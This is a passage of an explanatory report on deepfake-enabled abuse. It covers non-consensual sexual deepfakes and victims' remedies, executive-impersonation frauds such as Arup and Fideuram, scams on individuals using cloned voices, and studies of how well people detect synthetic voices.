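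The 4chan result is also hard to interpret because the site was offline from 14 to 25 April, and the vote came just as its users were returning. With only ten sections to rank, a section would come first by chance one time in ten.

Because the vote and the closure were a week apart, the study can't separate their effects. It also couldn't test the removal duty, which began almost eight months after the data end. The new criminal offense took effect during the study, but the first conviction was still almost a year away. The study therefore mostly shows how people reacted to a law that nobody had yet visibly enforced. Medeiros and colleagues similarly found that many users of the forums they studied knew about the laws but weren't worried by them.

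The study also counted posts rather than viewers. The closure of MrDeepFakes may have made its videos harder to find even if people kept making new ones elsewhere. For a woman in one of the old videos, this reduced visibility could matter more than the total number of posts.

### What a victim can do

Someone who finds a sexual deepfake of herself should record the web address, the account name and the date before reporting it, because the evidence may disappear when the picture is removed. She can save a screenshot if the picture shows an adult. If it shows a child, keeping a copy may be illegal, so it is safer to note its location and contact the police or a child-protection hotline.

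She can then ask the platform to remove the image, though Basha points out that many victims can't find where to report one. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that an American victim can complain to the agency if the platform hasn't removed the image 48 hours after her request. The complaint may lead to action against the platform, but it doesn't itself take the image down.

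Some sites won't cooperate. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that Website A had no formal removal process and didn't seem to honour requests. Its records pointed to Belize, and it used several web addresses and service providers. On 4chan, posts usually disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request, but outside archives keep copies. Ofcom has fined 4chan, which disputes the regulator's authority over it. When a site refuses, a victim can ask search engines to hide the page, but people who have the address can still visit it.

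A copyright complaint may be quicker, as the audit of X suggests, but only the copyright owner or their agent can make one. A woman can therefore complain if the deepfake was made from a selfie she took, but usually not if it was made from her school portrait. She also has to give her name and contact details, which the platform may pass on to the person who posted the deepfake.

A victim can also use StopNCII, the database of image fingerprints (hashes) that Ofcom suggests to platforms. Her device creates the fingerprint, so she doesn't have to upload the picture. But she needs a copy of the image, and the fingerprint helps only on platforms that use the database.

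Police can identify an anonymous deepfake maker, which a victim usually can't do alone, but the Ohio and Seoul cases show that this can be slow. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act extends the time limit for prosecuting the basic offence of sharing an intimate image to as much as three years. That should help women who find an image long after someone posted it. Courts can also order an offender to delete images, but only after a conviction.

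Suing is expensive, and the victim has to identify a defendant. A 2022 federal law lets Americans claim damages when somebody discloses their intimate images, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unsettled whether the law covers deepfakes. The DEFIANCE bill would cover them explicitly. New York lets victims seek a court order requiring a website to remove an image permanently. Victims don't have to find the person who made the image, but its removal still depends on the website obeying the order.

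Desperate victims may also pay a private company for help. In October 2026 the FTC sued a firm that offered help to victims of *sextortion* (blackmail with intimate images). The agency accused the firm of misleading customers into believing that it would identify the criminals and stop the blackmail. A federal court has temporarily halted the firm's activities.

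## Fraud on companies by impersonating executives

Executive impersonation fraud, also known as CEO fraud or fake president fraud, means posing as a company's leader or adviser to get an employee to send money. It overlaps with *business email compromise*, in which criminals use hacked or imitated email accounts to divert payments, but many of those email frauds involve a fake supplier's invoice rather than an impersonated executive.

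The fraudster usually tells the employee that the payment is for a secret takeover. This explains why the sum is large, why the company has never paid the recipient before and why the employee mustn't tell colleagues. It also explains why a lawyer the employee has never met would call with the account details.

### From email to video call

Fraudsters impersonated executives long before they could copy a voice. In 2005 and 2006, Gilbert Chikli telephoned staff at French banks and companies, posing first as their chief executive and then as an intelligence agent. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) describes a 2018 US case in which a court sentenced a man to 43 months in prison for his part in a ring that posed as executives and requested money for "secret" takeovers.

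Impersonating an executive by email worked well against Medidata, an American software company. In September 2014 an accounts employee received a message that seemed to come from the company's president. It described a confidential acquisition and told her to expect a call from a lawyer. The "lawyer" rang the same day and demanded a transfer. The employee said she needed an email from the president and approval from two senior colleagues, so the fraudsters sent all three another fake email. The colleagues approved the payment, and Medidata sent almost $4.8 million. Two days later the "lawyer" asked for more. One of the colleagues noticed an odd reply address, and the employee wrote to the real president, who knew nothing about it.

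Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) mentions an earlier loss at Maire Tecnimont, an Italian engineering group. In 2018, fraudsters posing as the group's chief executive emailed the head of its Indian subsidiary, then held conference calls about a secret acquisition in China. Different people played the chief executive, a Swiss lawyer and other managers. The subsidiary sent about $18.6 million in three transfers. Reports of the case don't mention AI.

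In the best-known early case with a cloned voice, the chief executive of a UK energy company was tricked into sending $243,000 in 2019. He thought he was talking to his boss at the German parent company, because he recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice. The caller told him to send the money to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. When the caller asked for a second payment, the chief executive noticed that a promised refund hadn't arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, and he refused. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI, but nobody has published a recording that would let others check.

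Fraudsters impersonated people on video calls before they used deepfakes. From 2015, a gang posing as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, asked wealthy people for money to free hostages. For some Skype calls, one member wore a silicone mask of Le Drian's face and sat in a dimly lit copy of his office. The victims paid more than €50 million. In 2020 a Paris court convicted Chikli of organising the fraud.

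### Arup

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. It mentioned a confidential transaction, and he suspected a scam. He then joined a video conference where he saw and heard the finance chief and several apparent colleagues, all of them fake. The call reassured him, and he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud about a week later, when he checked with head office.

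Hong Kong police thought the fraudsters had probably prepared the meeting video in advance, using public footage of the executives and adding synthetic voices, though retellings often describe a live conversation with deepfakes. The employee introduced himself, but the people on screen didn't really talk with him. They gave their instructions, the meeting ended abruptly, and the fraudsters gave further orders by message and in other calls. Retellings get other details wrong too. For example, Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) calls the victim a Hong Kong financial institution.

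If the video was recorded rather than live, the employee could have exposed the fraud by asking an unexpected question, which a recording can't answer. But few junior employees would interrupt a meeting of senior managers to check whether the managers are real.

### Fideuram

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. On 23 February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The most detailed account, by Williams, is based on a Milan court's seizure order. It appeared on a minor news site, but its figures add up and broadly match those in larger outlets.

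The message came from a number Molesini didn't know, but its tone and references seemed right. The false Messina said he wanted to buy a foreign bank and that the deal had to go through Fideuram to stay secret. According to Il Post, he also said technical problems kept Intesa from paying directly. The sum was close to €100 million, which was plausible for a bank that manages about €450 billion.

Molesini then had a call from someone who sounded like a senior partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, whom he knew personally. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed sources, that the callers had used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. The impostor had Molesini sign a confidentiality agreement and supplied a power of attorney, apparently signed by Intesa's leaders, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper.

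The fraudsters had separately messaged Fideuram's head of finance on WhatsApp, posing as a chief executive, and told him that Molesini would soon ask for urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini did ask, each man seemed to confirm what the other had been told.

Fideuram sent €95.18 million in three days. According to Williams, it sent one payment of €4.98 million to Portugal on 23 February, six more to Portuguese companies the next day, and four totalling €42.565 million to Hong Kong on 25 February. That day the Portuguese bank BPI warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Il Giornale instead reports that Fideuram's internal checks raised the alarm. Both accounts may be true, since a warning from another bank would prompt internal checks.

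Reuters' sources put the recovered money at roughly €53 million and the missing money at €36 million, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. The seizure order, as Williams describes it, would close the gap, with all €42.565 million returned from Hong Kong, another €13.1 million blocked by BPI and about €39.5 million missing. The smaller numbers may be rounded down, because il Giornale gives "more than" €40 million returned and "at least" €36 million missing. Until Fideuram gets back the €13.1 million frozen in Portugal, its net loss is about €52.6 million.

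How much Fideuram recovered seems to have depended on how soon the transfers were caught. It got back everything it had sent to Hong Kong on the last day, but BPI blocked only about a quarter of the €52.6 million sent to Portugal on the first two days. The rest had already been moved through other accounts and into cryptocurrency.

Milan prosecutors are investigating one foreign national on suspicion of computer fraud. None of Fideuram's executives is under investigation, according to Reuters' sources. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

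### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men over a scheme that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies around the world. Police had arrested two of them in Spain and one in Britain, and the United States is seeking their extradition. No court has tested the allegations.

According to the prosecutors' account in McClallen (2026), *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence*, the fraudsters typically posed as a company's chief executive and asked an employee for help with a confidential transaction. They imitated the executive's voice or image on calls, then sent the employee to lawyers at a large international firm who were supposedly working on the deal. The fraudsters also posed as these lawyers, one of whom eventually told the employee where to wire the money.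 Prosecutors call the technology "super intelligence", but they describe voice and image cloning.

Prosecutors identify six of the companies by industry and location rather than by name, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

| Company | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, UK | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
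| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These losses total about $31.9 million, or a quarter of the alleged $129 million. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the prosecutors' press release doesn't mention whether anyone has recovered money. The $129 million is therefore best read as the loss before any recoveries.

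The alleged scheme relied heavily on ordinary acting. Prosecutors allege that one defendant mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to stop employees from talking to their colleagues. An employee who has never spoken to a particular lawyer can't tell whether the voice is his, so the script may matter more than voice cloning for that role.

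CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that three men allegedly targeted thousands of companies, but most attempts probably failed. The six losses it lists average about $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the $129 million total means about 24 companies paid, or roughly one in 80 if the men approached 2,000.

### Did the deepfake cause the loss?

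The argument that a deepfake caused a company's loss has four premises:

1. The voice or video was a deepfake.
2. The person who authorised the payment believed it.
3. Without it, that person would not have paid.
4. The company then failed to stop the payment or get the money back.

The evidence that the fraudsters used deepfakes varies by case. Police examined the Arup case and explained how the fraudsters had probably made the video. The Fideuram claim rests on unnamed sources and an Italian newspaper's reporting, and the New York claim is still an allegation. None of these accounts is implausible, but a deceived employee has a reason to say the voice was perfect, because being fooled by advanced AI is less embarrassing than being fooled by a persuasive stranger.

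The second premise is strongest for Arup, because the employee doubted the first message and paid only after the video call. The Fideuram case is more complicated because two people had to be convinced. Molesini recognised the lawyer's voice, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the head of finance heard a clone. A text message, followed by a genuine request from his chairman, persuaded him.

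The third premise is the hardest to establish. Medidata paid after emails and a call from a lawyer nobody there knew, and the Maire Tecnimont subsidiary paid after conference calls with human actors. So the same story can cost companies millions without a deepfake. But it might not have worked on the Arup employee, who had already seen through the message. He might have believed actors on a conference call, or noticed that the finance chief didn't sound like himself. The video probably made the difference in his case. At Fideuram the clone may have mattered less, since Molesini had apparently accepted the false Messina's message before the lawyer rang. A call from an unfamiliar lawyer at the same firm might have been enough.

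Because the New York case involves so many attempts, it is better to ask how much the deepfakes added to the total loss. Suppose the gang's clones persuaded 1.2% of companies and ordinary callers would have persuaded 0.9%. The clones then account for a quarter of the successes and, if the payments were of similar size, about $32 million of the $129 million. If ordinary callers would have persuaded only 0.3%, the clones account for three-quarters, or about $97 million. Nobody has measured the success rate for ordinary callers, and prosecutors don't need it to prove fraud.

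The size of the losses doesn't settle the matter either. *25 Defendants Convicted in International $215M Scam That Targeted 1,000+ Victims* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, describes an email hacking scheme that took about $215 million from more than 1,000 victims. The average loss was at most about $215,000, far below the $5.3 million average for the six companies in New York. Deepfakes may persuade people to send larger sums, but the New York gang also allegedly sought out employees who could move millions. Maire Tecnimont's subsidiary lost more than three times the New York average to fraudsters who are not known to have used AI.

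Under the fourth premise, the company is partly responsible. If Arup's employee had needed to ring the finance chief on a known number before each transfer, the firm would probably have lost nothing. The video and the lack of this check can both be causes, in the sense that the loss required both. Companies can change how they approve payments, even though they can't stop criminals from cloning their executives' voices.

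Secrecy did more than any other part of the story to disable those checks. An employee who believes a takeover is confidential won't ask the colleague who could tell her it doesn't exist. Without the secrecy, even an excellent clone could fail as soon as someone mentioned the deal to a coworker. Urgency gives the employee less time to become suspicious, and the fake lawyer seems to be an independent source although he belongs to the same gang.

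### Attempts that failed

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The impostor, writing from an unfamiliar number, mentioned a big acquisition and a confidentiality agreement, then called and spoke in what sounded like Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

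Fraudsters had tried something more elaborate on WPP, a British advertising group, a few months earlier. They set up a WhatsApp account with a photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a video meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. In the meeting they used a voice clone and YouTube footage of another executive, while someone impersonated Read in the text chat. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, aiming to get money and personal details. WPP credited its staff's vigilance, including the agency head's, with stopping the fraud, but gave little detail about what made them suspicious.

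In 2024, an employee at LastPass, which makes password software, ignored calls, texts and a voicemail in the chief executive's cloned voice. They seemed suspicious because they were urgent and came through WhatsApp, which the company didn't normally use for business. Staff at Wiz, a security company, were suspicious because their chief executive's cloned voice didn't sound the way he usually does. The fraudsters had cloned it from a conference speech, and he sounds different when he is nervous on stage.

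Employees at these companies stopped the frauds without needing detection software. Ferrari's executive asked for something that only the real Vigna would know, and the LastPass employee distrusted the channel regardless of how the voice sounded. Those defences should still work as voice clones improve, but listening for a mechanical or anxious tone probably won't. These cases can't show how often such defences work, because companies are much more willing to publicise an attempt that an employee defeated than one that succeeded.

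All four of those attempts failed because the person approached became suspicious. A case in the New York indictment is more reassuring, because the company kept its money even though the deception worked. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that an employee of a New York investment firm received a message in October 2024 from someone posing as a chief executive, who asked for a confidentiality agreement and referred the employee to a lawyer. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment.

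A second approver helps only if they check the request independently. Three people at Medidata were involved in its payment, but all three relied on emails from the same fraudster. Fideuram's head of finance relied on his chairman, whom the gang had already deceived. An independent check would mean contacting the supposed source through a number already on file, and the approver would need to be free to do this even when the chairman had demanded secrecy.

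Calling back also fails if the employee uses the wrong number. In 2013 fraudsters posing as a supplier asked Apache, an American oil company, to send its payments to a new account. An employee called the number on the fraudsters' letter to confirm the change. Apache then sent about $7 million to the account but later recovered part of the money.

Companies can also delay first payments to new recipients. The delay does little harm when the payment is routine, but a real takeover sometimes requires quick payment. The rule has to apply to the chief executive too, because one who regularly demands exceptions teaches staff to grant them.

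Companies can still recover the money if they report a fraud quickly. In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore sent about $499,000 after a Zoom call with deepfakes of company executives. The fraudsters then asked for another $1.4 million, which made the director suspicious. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the whole first payment. A second demand also exposed the frauds on Medidata and the UK energy company. Fraudsters who stopped after one payment might have much longer to move the money.

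### Who bears the loss

The company usually bears the loss first, because someone with authority to make the payment ordered it. In the United States, a bank can normally charge an authorised transfer to the customer's account, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into ordering it. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court similarly held that, under English law, a bank must generally follow a customer's own clear instruction and has no duty to protect the customer from mistaken reasons for giving it.

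Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund many victims of such fraud up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers only payments within the UK by individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, so it excludes a company the size of Arup. A victim can sue the bank that received the money, but would usually have to show that the bank ignored clear signs of fraud.

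Insurers sometimes bear the loss. Euler Hermes paid the energy company's claim in full. Other companies have gone to court over the wording of their policies. Medidata's insurer refused to pay a claim under its policy's computer fraud clause, but a federal appeals court ruled for Medidata in 2018 because the fraudsters had manipulated its email system to disguise their messages. Apache lost a similar case in 2016, when another appeals court held that the fraudulent email was only incidental to a longer deception that included telephone calls.

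That reasoning could matter to a company deceived by a cloned voice into sending millions of dollars. The company might argue that the clone was a computer fraud, and its insurer might reply that the company lost the money because of a false story, a fake lawyer and an employee who didn't check. They would be disputing the third premise of the causal argument.

Many insurers now offer specific cover for payments made by deceived employees, but they often limit it to $250,000 or less and may require the company to have called back to verify the request before paying. With a $250,000 limit, the Rhode Island bank in the New York case would recover less than a tenth of its alleged $2.7 million loss.

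Companies seldom recover much from the employee who sent the money, because employees rarely have millions. In *Peebles Media Group v Reilly* (2019), a Scottish publisher had dismissed an employee who sent more than £193,000 to fraudsters posing as her boss by email. It sued her for the roughly £108,000 that its bank hadn't refunded, but the court rejected the claim.

Senior managers have more to fear, because they are responsible for the controls. FACC, an Austrian aerospace supplier, lost around €50 million in 2016 to emails from someone posing as its chief executive. It dismissed its finance chief and then its chief executive, and later sued them for €10 million over inadequate controls. Fideuram has apparently taken no action against Molesini, according to il Giornale.

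Trusts own Arup on behalf of its employees, who share in its profits, so any money the firm didn't recover could have reduced what the deceived employee's colleagues received.

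## Fraud and extortion against individuals

A company can require a second employee to approve a large payment, but people sending their own savings usually decide alone. Fraudsters use four main schemes against individuals, and some require a more convincing deepfake than others.

| Scheme | What the fake must achieve | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Relative in trouble | Sound like one familiar person for a few seconds | A sobbing actor on a bad line |
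| Invented romance | Keep someone believing for months that the partner is real | Stolen photographs and excuses for avoiding video calls |
| Celebrity investment advice | Persuade a few of the many people who see it to leave a phone number | A made-up newspaper interview |
| Threat to publish a sexual image | Make the victim fear how other people will react | A real image, which the blackmailer would have to obtain |

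### A relative in trouble

In the older version of this fraud, the caller says something like "Grandma, it's me" and waits for her to supply a name. He is crying, which seems to explain why his voice sounds odd. He says he has crashed a car and the police are holding him, and begs her not to tell his parents. An accomplice posing as a lawyer then takes the phone, does most of the talking and explains how to pay the bail.

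A caller with a voice clone can give the grandson's name and sound like him. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters who imitate grandchildren in real time and invent a legal or medical emergency. But a clone takes more preparation, because the fraudsters need a recording of the grandson and have to know who his grandmother is. An actor who sobs into the phone can call any number on a list.

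Scammers who impersonate relatives by phone may not need voice cloning. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over calls from the Montreal area that allegedly took more than $21 million from older Americans. The callers posed as grandchildren who needed bail money, and the prosecutors didn't mention voice cloning in their announcement.

Confirmed cases in which fraudsters cloned a relative's voice are harder to find. In 2023 a Canadian couple paid C$21,000 after a caller posing as a lawyer told them that their son had killed a diplomat in a car crash, then put someone they believed was their son on the line. The son suspected that somebody had cloned his voice from snowmobiling videos he had posted. He may be right, but the family inferred this, and parents deceived by an ordinary impersonator would naturally also say that the voice sounded like their son's. *Essential, Yet Overlooked*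 (2026), a study of blind and partially sighted people, includes an interview in which a woman said that older people she knew had received fake emergency calls with AI voices, but the same doubt applies to her account.

A police case in Rome offers somewhat better evidence. In June 2026, officers broke up a €900,000 fraud whose callers cloned the voices of victims' relatives and made their calls appear to come from official numbers, according to Zazoom's *Roma smantellata truffa da 900mila euro con IA e spoofing* (2026). Zazoom is a news aggregator, and its short summary does not explain how the police knew that the voices were clones. In the United States, the FBI includes losses from "family in distress" calls in the $893 million of AI-related losses reported for 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*, but complainants rarely have a recording either.

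The family of the woman in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* now uses code words to check that a distress call is genuine. A code word works however good the voice clone is, provided that the person called remembers to ask for it while frightened. Ringing the relative on their usual number also works. In focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over, LaRubbio and colleagues found that participants often relied on people they trusted to help them recognise scams. This helps explain why a scammer posing as a grandson begs the grandmother to keep his supposed accident secret.

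### The false defence minister

The best-documented voice-clone fraud on an individual used the same kind of urgent appeal, but the caller imitated a minister instead of a relative. In early 2025, several of Italy's richest business people received calls that seemed to come from government offices in Rome. According to tech360.tv, people posing as defence ministry officials passed the phone to someone who claimed to be the minister, Guido Crosetto. The impostor asked for money to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East and said the government couldn't be directly involved.

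Massimo Moratti, a 79-year-old oilman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, made two payments totalling almost €1 million. He believed he would get the money back, according to Geo News' *Scammer defrauds Italian businessman of €1m using AI voice*. The fraudsters allegedly asked him for another million.

Investigators traced Moratti's money to the Netherlands within days and froze it. The Italian news agency ANSA (2025) reported that by 20 February, €980,000 was being returned to him. Two Dutch account holders were under investigation for conspiracy to commit fraud and for impersonation, but the police were still looking for the organisers. Reuters confirmed in 2026 that the money had been recovered.

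The evidence that the callers cloned Crosetto's voice is weaker than the evidence for the payments. Crosetto said that the fraudsters had faked his voice, and tech360.tv reports that he attributed this to AI. But ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) says only that the callers "allegedly" used an AI voice. Investigators later took statements from everyone who had spoken to the false minister, a false general or their supposed staff. Those witnesses could say that the voice sounded like Crosetto's, but not whether it came from software or a good mimic.

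Moratti might also have paid without a clone. The gang that impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian used a similar ransom story successfully without AI. The story suited Moratti particularly well. *Moratti defrauded by fake Crosetto, the perfect trap for the oilman* (2025), a La Repubblica article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that he had given generously and quietly to a friend's war hospitals for years. He said afterwards that "it seemed absolutely all true".

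ANSA names nine other business people or families whom the gang approached, including Giorgio Armani and Prada's Patrizio Bertelli. As far as investigators could establish, none of them paid. Some of the calls reached only their staff, so it is unclear how many people heard the voice and rejected it.

### Can people recognise a fake?

Someone who answers a call in a relative's cloned voice has to judge whether the voice is the relative's and whether a machine produced it. Researchers have mostly tested these judgments separately.

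Sun and colleagues take their figure of 80% for how often listeners match a clone to the real speaker from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024). Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 volunteers from short recordings. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. The median listener answered yes for 83% of the pairs that combined a clone with its source, 100% of the pairs of real clips from one person, and 11% of the pairs from two people with similar voices.

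Tang and Groh got a lower figure for clones, 59%, but their listeners also rejected more of the genuine pairs. The listeners accepted 91% of genuine pairs cut from one recording, but only 69% of those from different recordings. Barrington and colleagues' volunteers each recorded all their clips through one web application, probably with the same microphone, so similar room noise and sound quality may have made their voices easier to match. This could account for much of the difference between the two studies.

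Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group of 300 listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated. This group did worse, correctly identifying 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports broadly similar results from a larger experiment. In an online game, 1,768 people heard one clip at a time and marked it as real or fake. The fakes came from 138 systems. Players identified 71% of all the fakes, but only 61% of those from commercial services, which fraudsters can easily use. The players may have done better than the public would, because the game attracted people interested in the subject and told them the right answer after each clip.

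Players also misjudged real voices, identifying 64% of them correctly, compared with 73% in a similar study in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine recordings. That is plausible, but at least some of the real clips in the newer study came from different collections and may have been harder to judge. If people have become more suspicious, a grandmother might hang up on a grandson who really is in hospital. Calling him back protects her both from that mistake and from trusting a faked voice.

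Few experiments on detecting AI voices resemble a fraudulent call, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer by using the opening lines of scam calls, such as a warning from a bank. Two American men and two AI voices read the same scripts, with the same "uh"s and pauses, in calm and urgent versions. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The men may have sounded stilted reading scripted hesitations, and with only two of them and 16 clips in total, that could explain the result. The AI voices were also stock voices rather than clones, so the experiment can't show whether people would recognise an imitation of someone they know.

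Knowing a speaker's voice should help people detect a clone, but the evidence is limited. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier experiments, including one in which participants recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because participants chose from five answers, including "no idea". The result also may not apply to relatives, since a student knows a professor's voice less well than a mother knows her daughter's.

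Gohsen and colleagues also tested whether distraction makes people easier to fool. They played real and cloned newsreaders' voices to 30 people, who did a simple memory task while listening. The task didn't generally make them less accurate, and people who watched related news footage while listening did better. But a memory task in a laboratory doesn't reproduce the distress of being told that your grandson is in jail.

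People sometimes notice a difference in synthetic speech without realising what it means. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark any parts of a recording they thought were synthetic. The participants detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance, yet they still rated its quality differently from that of real speech.

People find fake faces at least as hard to identify as fake voices. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies, with 86,155 participants in total, in which people were right 62% of the time for audio, about 57% for video and 53% for still images, and 55.5% across all media. Image and video generators have improved since those studies, so people probably do no better now.

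These percentages don't measure how often a fraud would succeed. Participants in most of the experiments knew they might hear a fake, which should have helped them. But they had no story or phone number to check and, unlike Ferrari's executive, couldn't question the caller.

### A romance with someone who isn't there

A romance fraudster contacts someone through a dating app or social media, spends weeks or months winning their affection, and then claims to need money for an emergency. In the older version, the fraudster uses a stranger's photographs and avoids video calls with excuses such as a broken camera or a posting on an oil rig. A cautious victim can search for the photographs online or insist on a video call. Generated pictures make the search useless, and a live face swap lets the fraudster accept the call.

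In 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people who had allegedly posed as attractive women and persuaded men across Asia to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. According to the police, the gang took about US$46 million through the platform and used deepfakes to change its members' appearance and voices when victims asked for a video call. The pictures and calls helped to maintain the deception. If the women's faces were invented, they do not meet the definition of a deepfake.

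In a French case, an interior designer known as Anne sent €830,000 to a fraudster posing as Brad Pitt. According to TheCable, she heard from an Instagram account in the name of Pitt's mother in February 2023, and from the fake Pitt soon afterwards. Protothema's *Fraudster pretending to be… Brad Pitt in love extorted over 800,000 euros* (2025) reports that he later told her he needed money for cancer treatment and that his divorce from Angelina Jolie had frozen his bank accounts.

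She received fake photographs of the actor and, according to NewsX, AI-generated videos, but the two never spoke by phone. Most of the deception took place in text messages over more than a year. A few fake selfies may have been crucial in persuading her at the start, but someone could also have made them with ordinary photo-editing software.

A similar fraud in Spain relied mainly on messages and emails. Two women lost a total of about a third of a million euros to a gang posing as Pitt. Police told Fortune (2024) that the gang had studied the women's social media accounts and picked them because they were depressed and lacked affection. Officers arrested five people, recovered €85,000 and found a diary of phrases for deceiving the victims. The similarity between the two cases suggests that the deepfakes accounted for only part of Anne's loss, but the size of that part is unknown.

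Anne's case has moved more slowly. In January 2025, police were searching for three fraudsters and the accounts that had received her money, according to Free Malaysia Today's *France launches probe into AI Brad Pitt scam* (2025). When Anne told her story on television that month, so many people mocked her that the broadcaster withdrew the programme. The mockery may have discouraged other victims from telling anyone.

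### Celebrities who recommend investments

This fraud starts with an advertisement or video in which a celebrity seems to recommend an investment. A viewer who responds leaves a phone number and pays a small deposit. An "adviser" then calls, and a website shows the deposit growing. The adviser urges the victim to invest more, perhaps with a loan. When the victim tries to withdraw the profits, the adviser demands a fee or tax first.

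In October 2026, a scam on YouTube used a clone of the Italian politician Roberto Vannacci's voice to promise €10,000 in return for €250. It claimed that Italy's prime minister and president guaranteed the scheme, according to Zazoom's *La truffa con la falsa voce di Vannacci* (2026). Most viewers presumably saw that the offer was absurd, but if a video reaches a million people and one in 10,000 pays the deposit, the gang has 100 people to telephone. This kind of deepfake can therefore work even if it is much less convincing than a clone of someone's daughter's voice.

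In the older version, the link led to a made-up newspaper interview with the celebrity. Martin Lewis, a British consumer journalist, sued Facebook in 2018 over fake advertisements that used his name and picture. He dropped the case the next year after the company agreed to give £3 million to an anti-scam project and create a tool for reporting such advertisements. Fraudsters then put him in deepfake videos instead.

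Deepfake advertisements can be one part of a larger fraud operation. In March 2025 the Guardian and other news organisations used leaked files to report that a call centre in Georgia had taken about $35 million from more than 6,000 people. Some of the advertisements that drew in victims were deepfakes of Lewis and other British celebrities. Georgian prosecutors opened an investigation and froze suspects' assets. Much of the money came from victims whom "advisers" had telephoned repeatedly, and some of those victims had never seen a deepfake, so the $35 million doesn't measure how much deepfakes added to the losses.

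A platform has more responsibility for a paid advertisement than for an ordinary post, because it takes money to show the advertisement and helps choose who sees it. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. The company banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged suspicious advertisers more. The higher prices were meant to discourage fraudsters, but Meta also earned more from those who paid them.

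Meta has since extended the use of face recognition to compare faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures. Since 2021, Google has required financial advertisers in Britain to prove that the financial regulator has authorised them. Neither check catches every fraud, because a gang can hijack an honest company's advertising account, disguise its advertisement as news or, as with Vannacci, use a voice without a face.

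Courts and lawmakers have started to consider making platforms pay. In June 2024 a US judge allowed the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest to proceed with a claim against Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness. Forrest is the person depicted, so winning his case wouldn't refund the people who sent money. Under an agreement EU negotiators reached in November 2025, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate a bank that had refunded the victim.

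### Threats with a fabricated image

In sextortion, the blackmailer may demand money, more images or something else. Blackmailers traditionally had to obtain a real image, often by posing as a young woman online and persuading a boy to undress on camera. Those without one bluffed, claiming in mass emails to have hacked the recipient's webcam. With a nudification app, a blackmailer can turn a photograph from social media into a fake nude to attach to the threat.

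The victim knows the picture is fake, so the blackmailer doesn't have to deceive anyone. The threat works because the victim's parents, classmates or employer might believe the picture is real, and their seeing it could humiliate the victim even if they don't. So someone who has never taken or sent a nude photograph can be blackmailed as easily as someone who has.

The FBI warned in June 2023 that more sextortion victims, including children, were reporting fake images made from their social media posts or video chats. In November 2024, more than 100 public servants in Singapore, including ministers, received emails containing compromising images with their faces edited in and a demand for US$50,000 in cryptocurrency. The government told them not to pay, and police investigated. The blackmailers probably chose these targets because their photographs and work addresses were easy to find and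 a scandal could end their careers.

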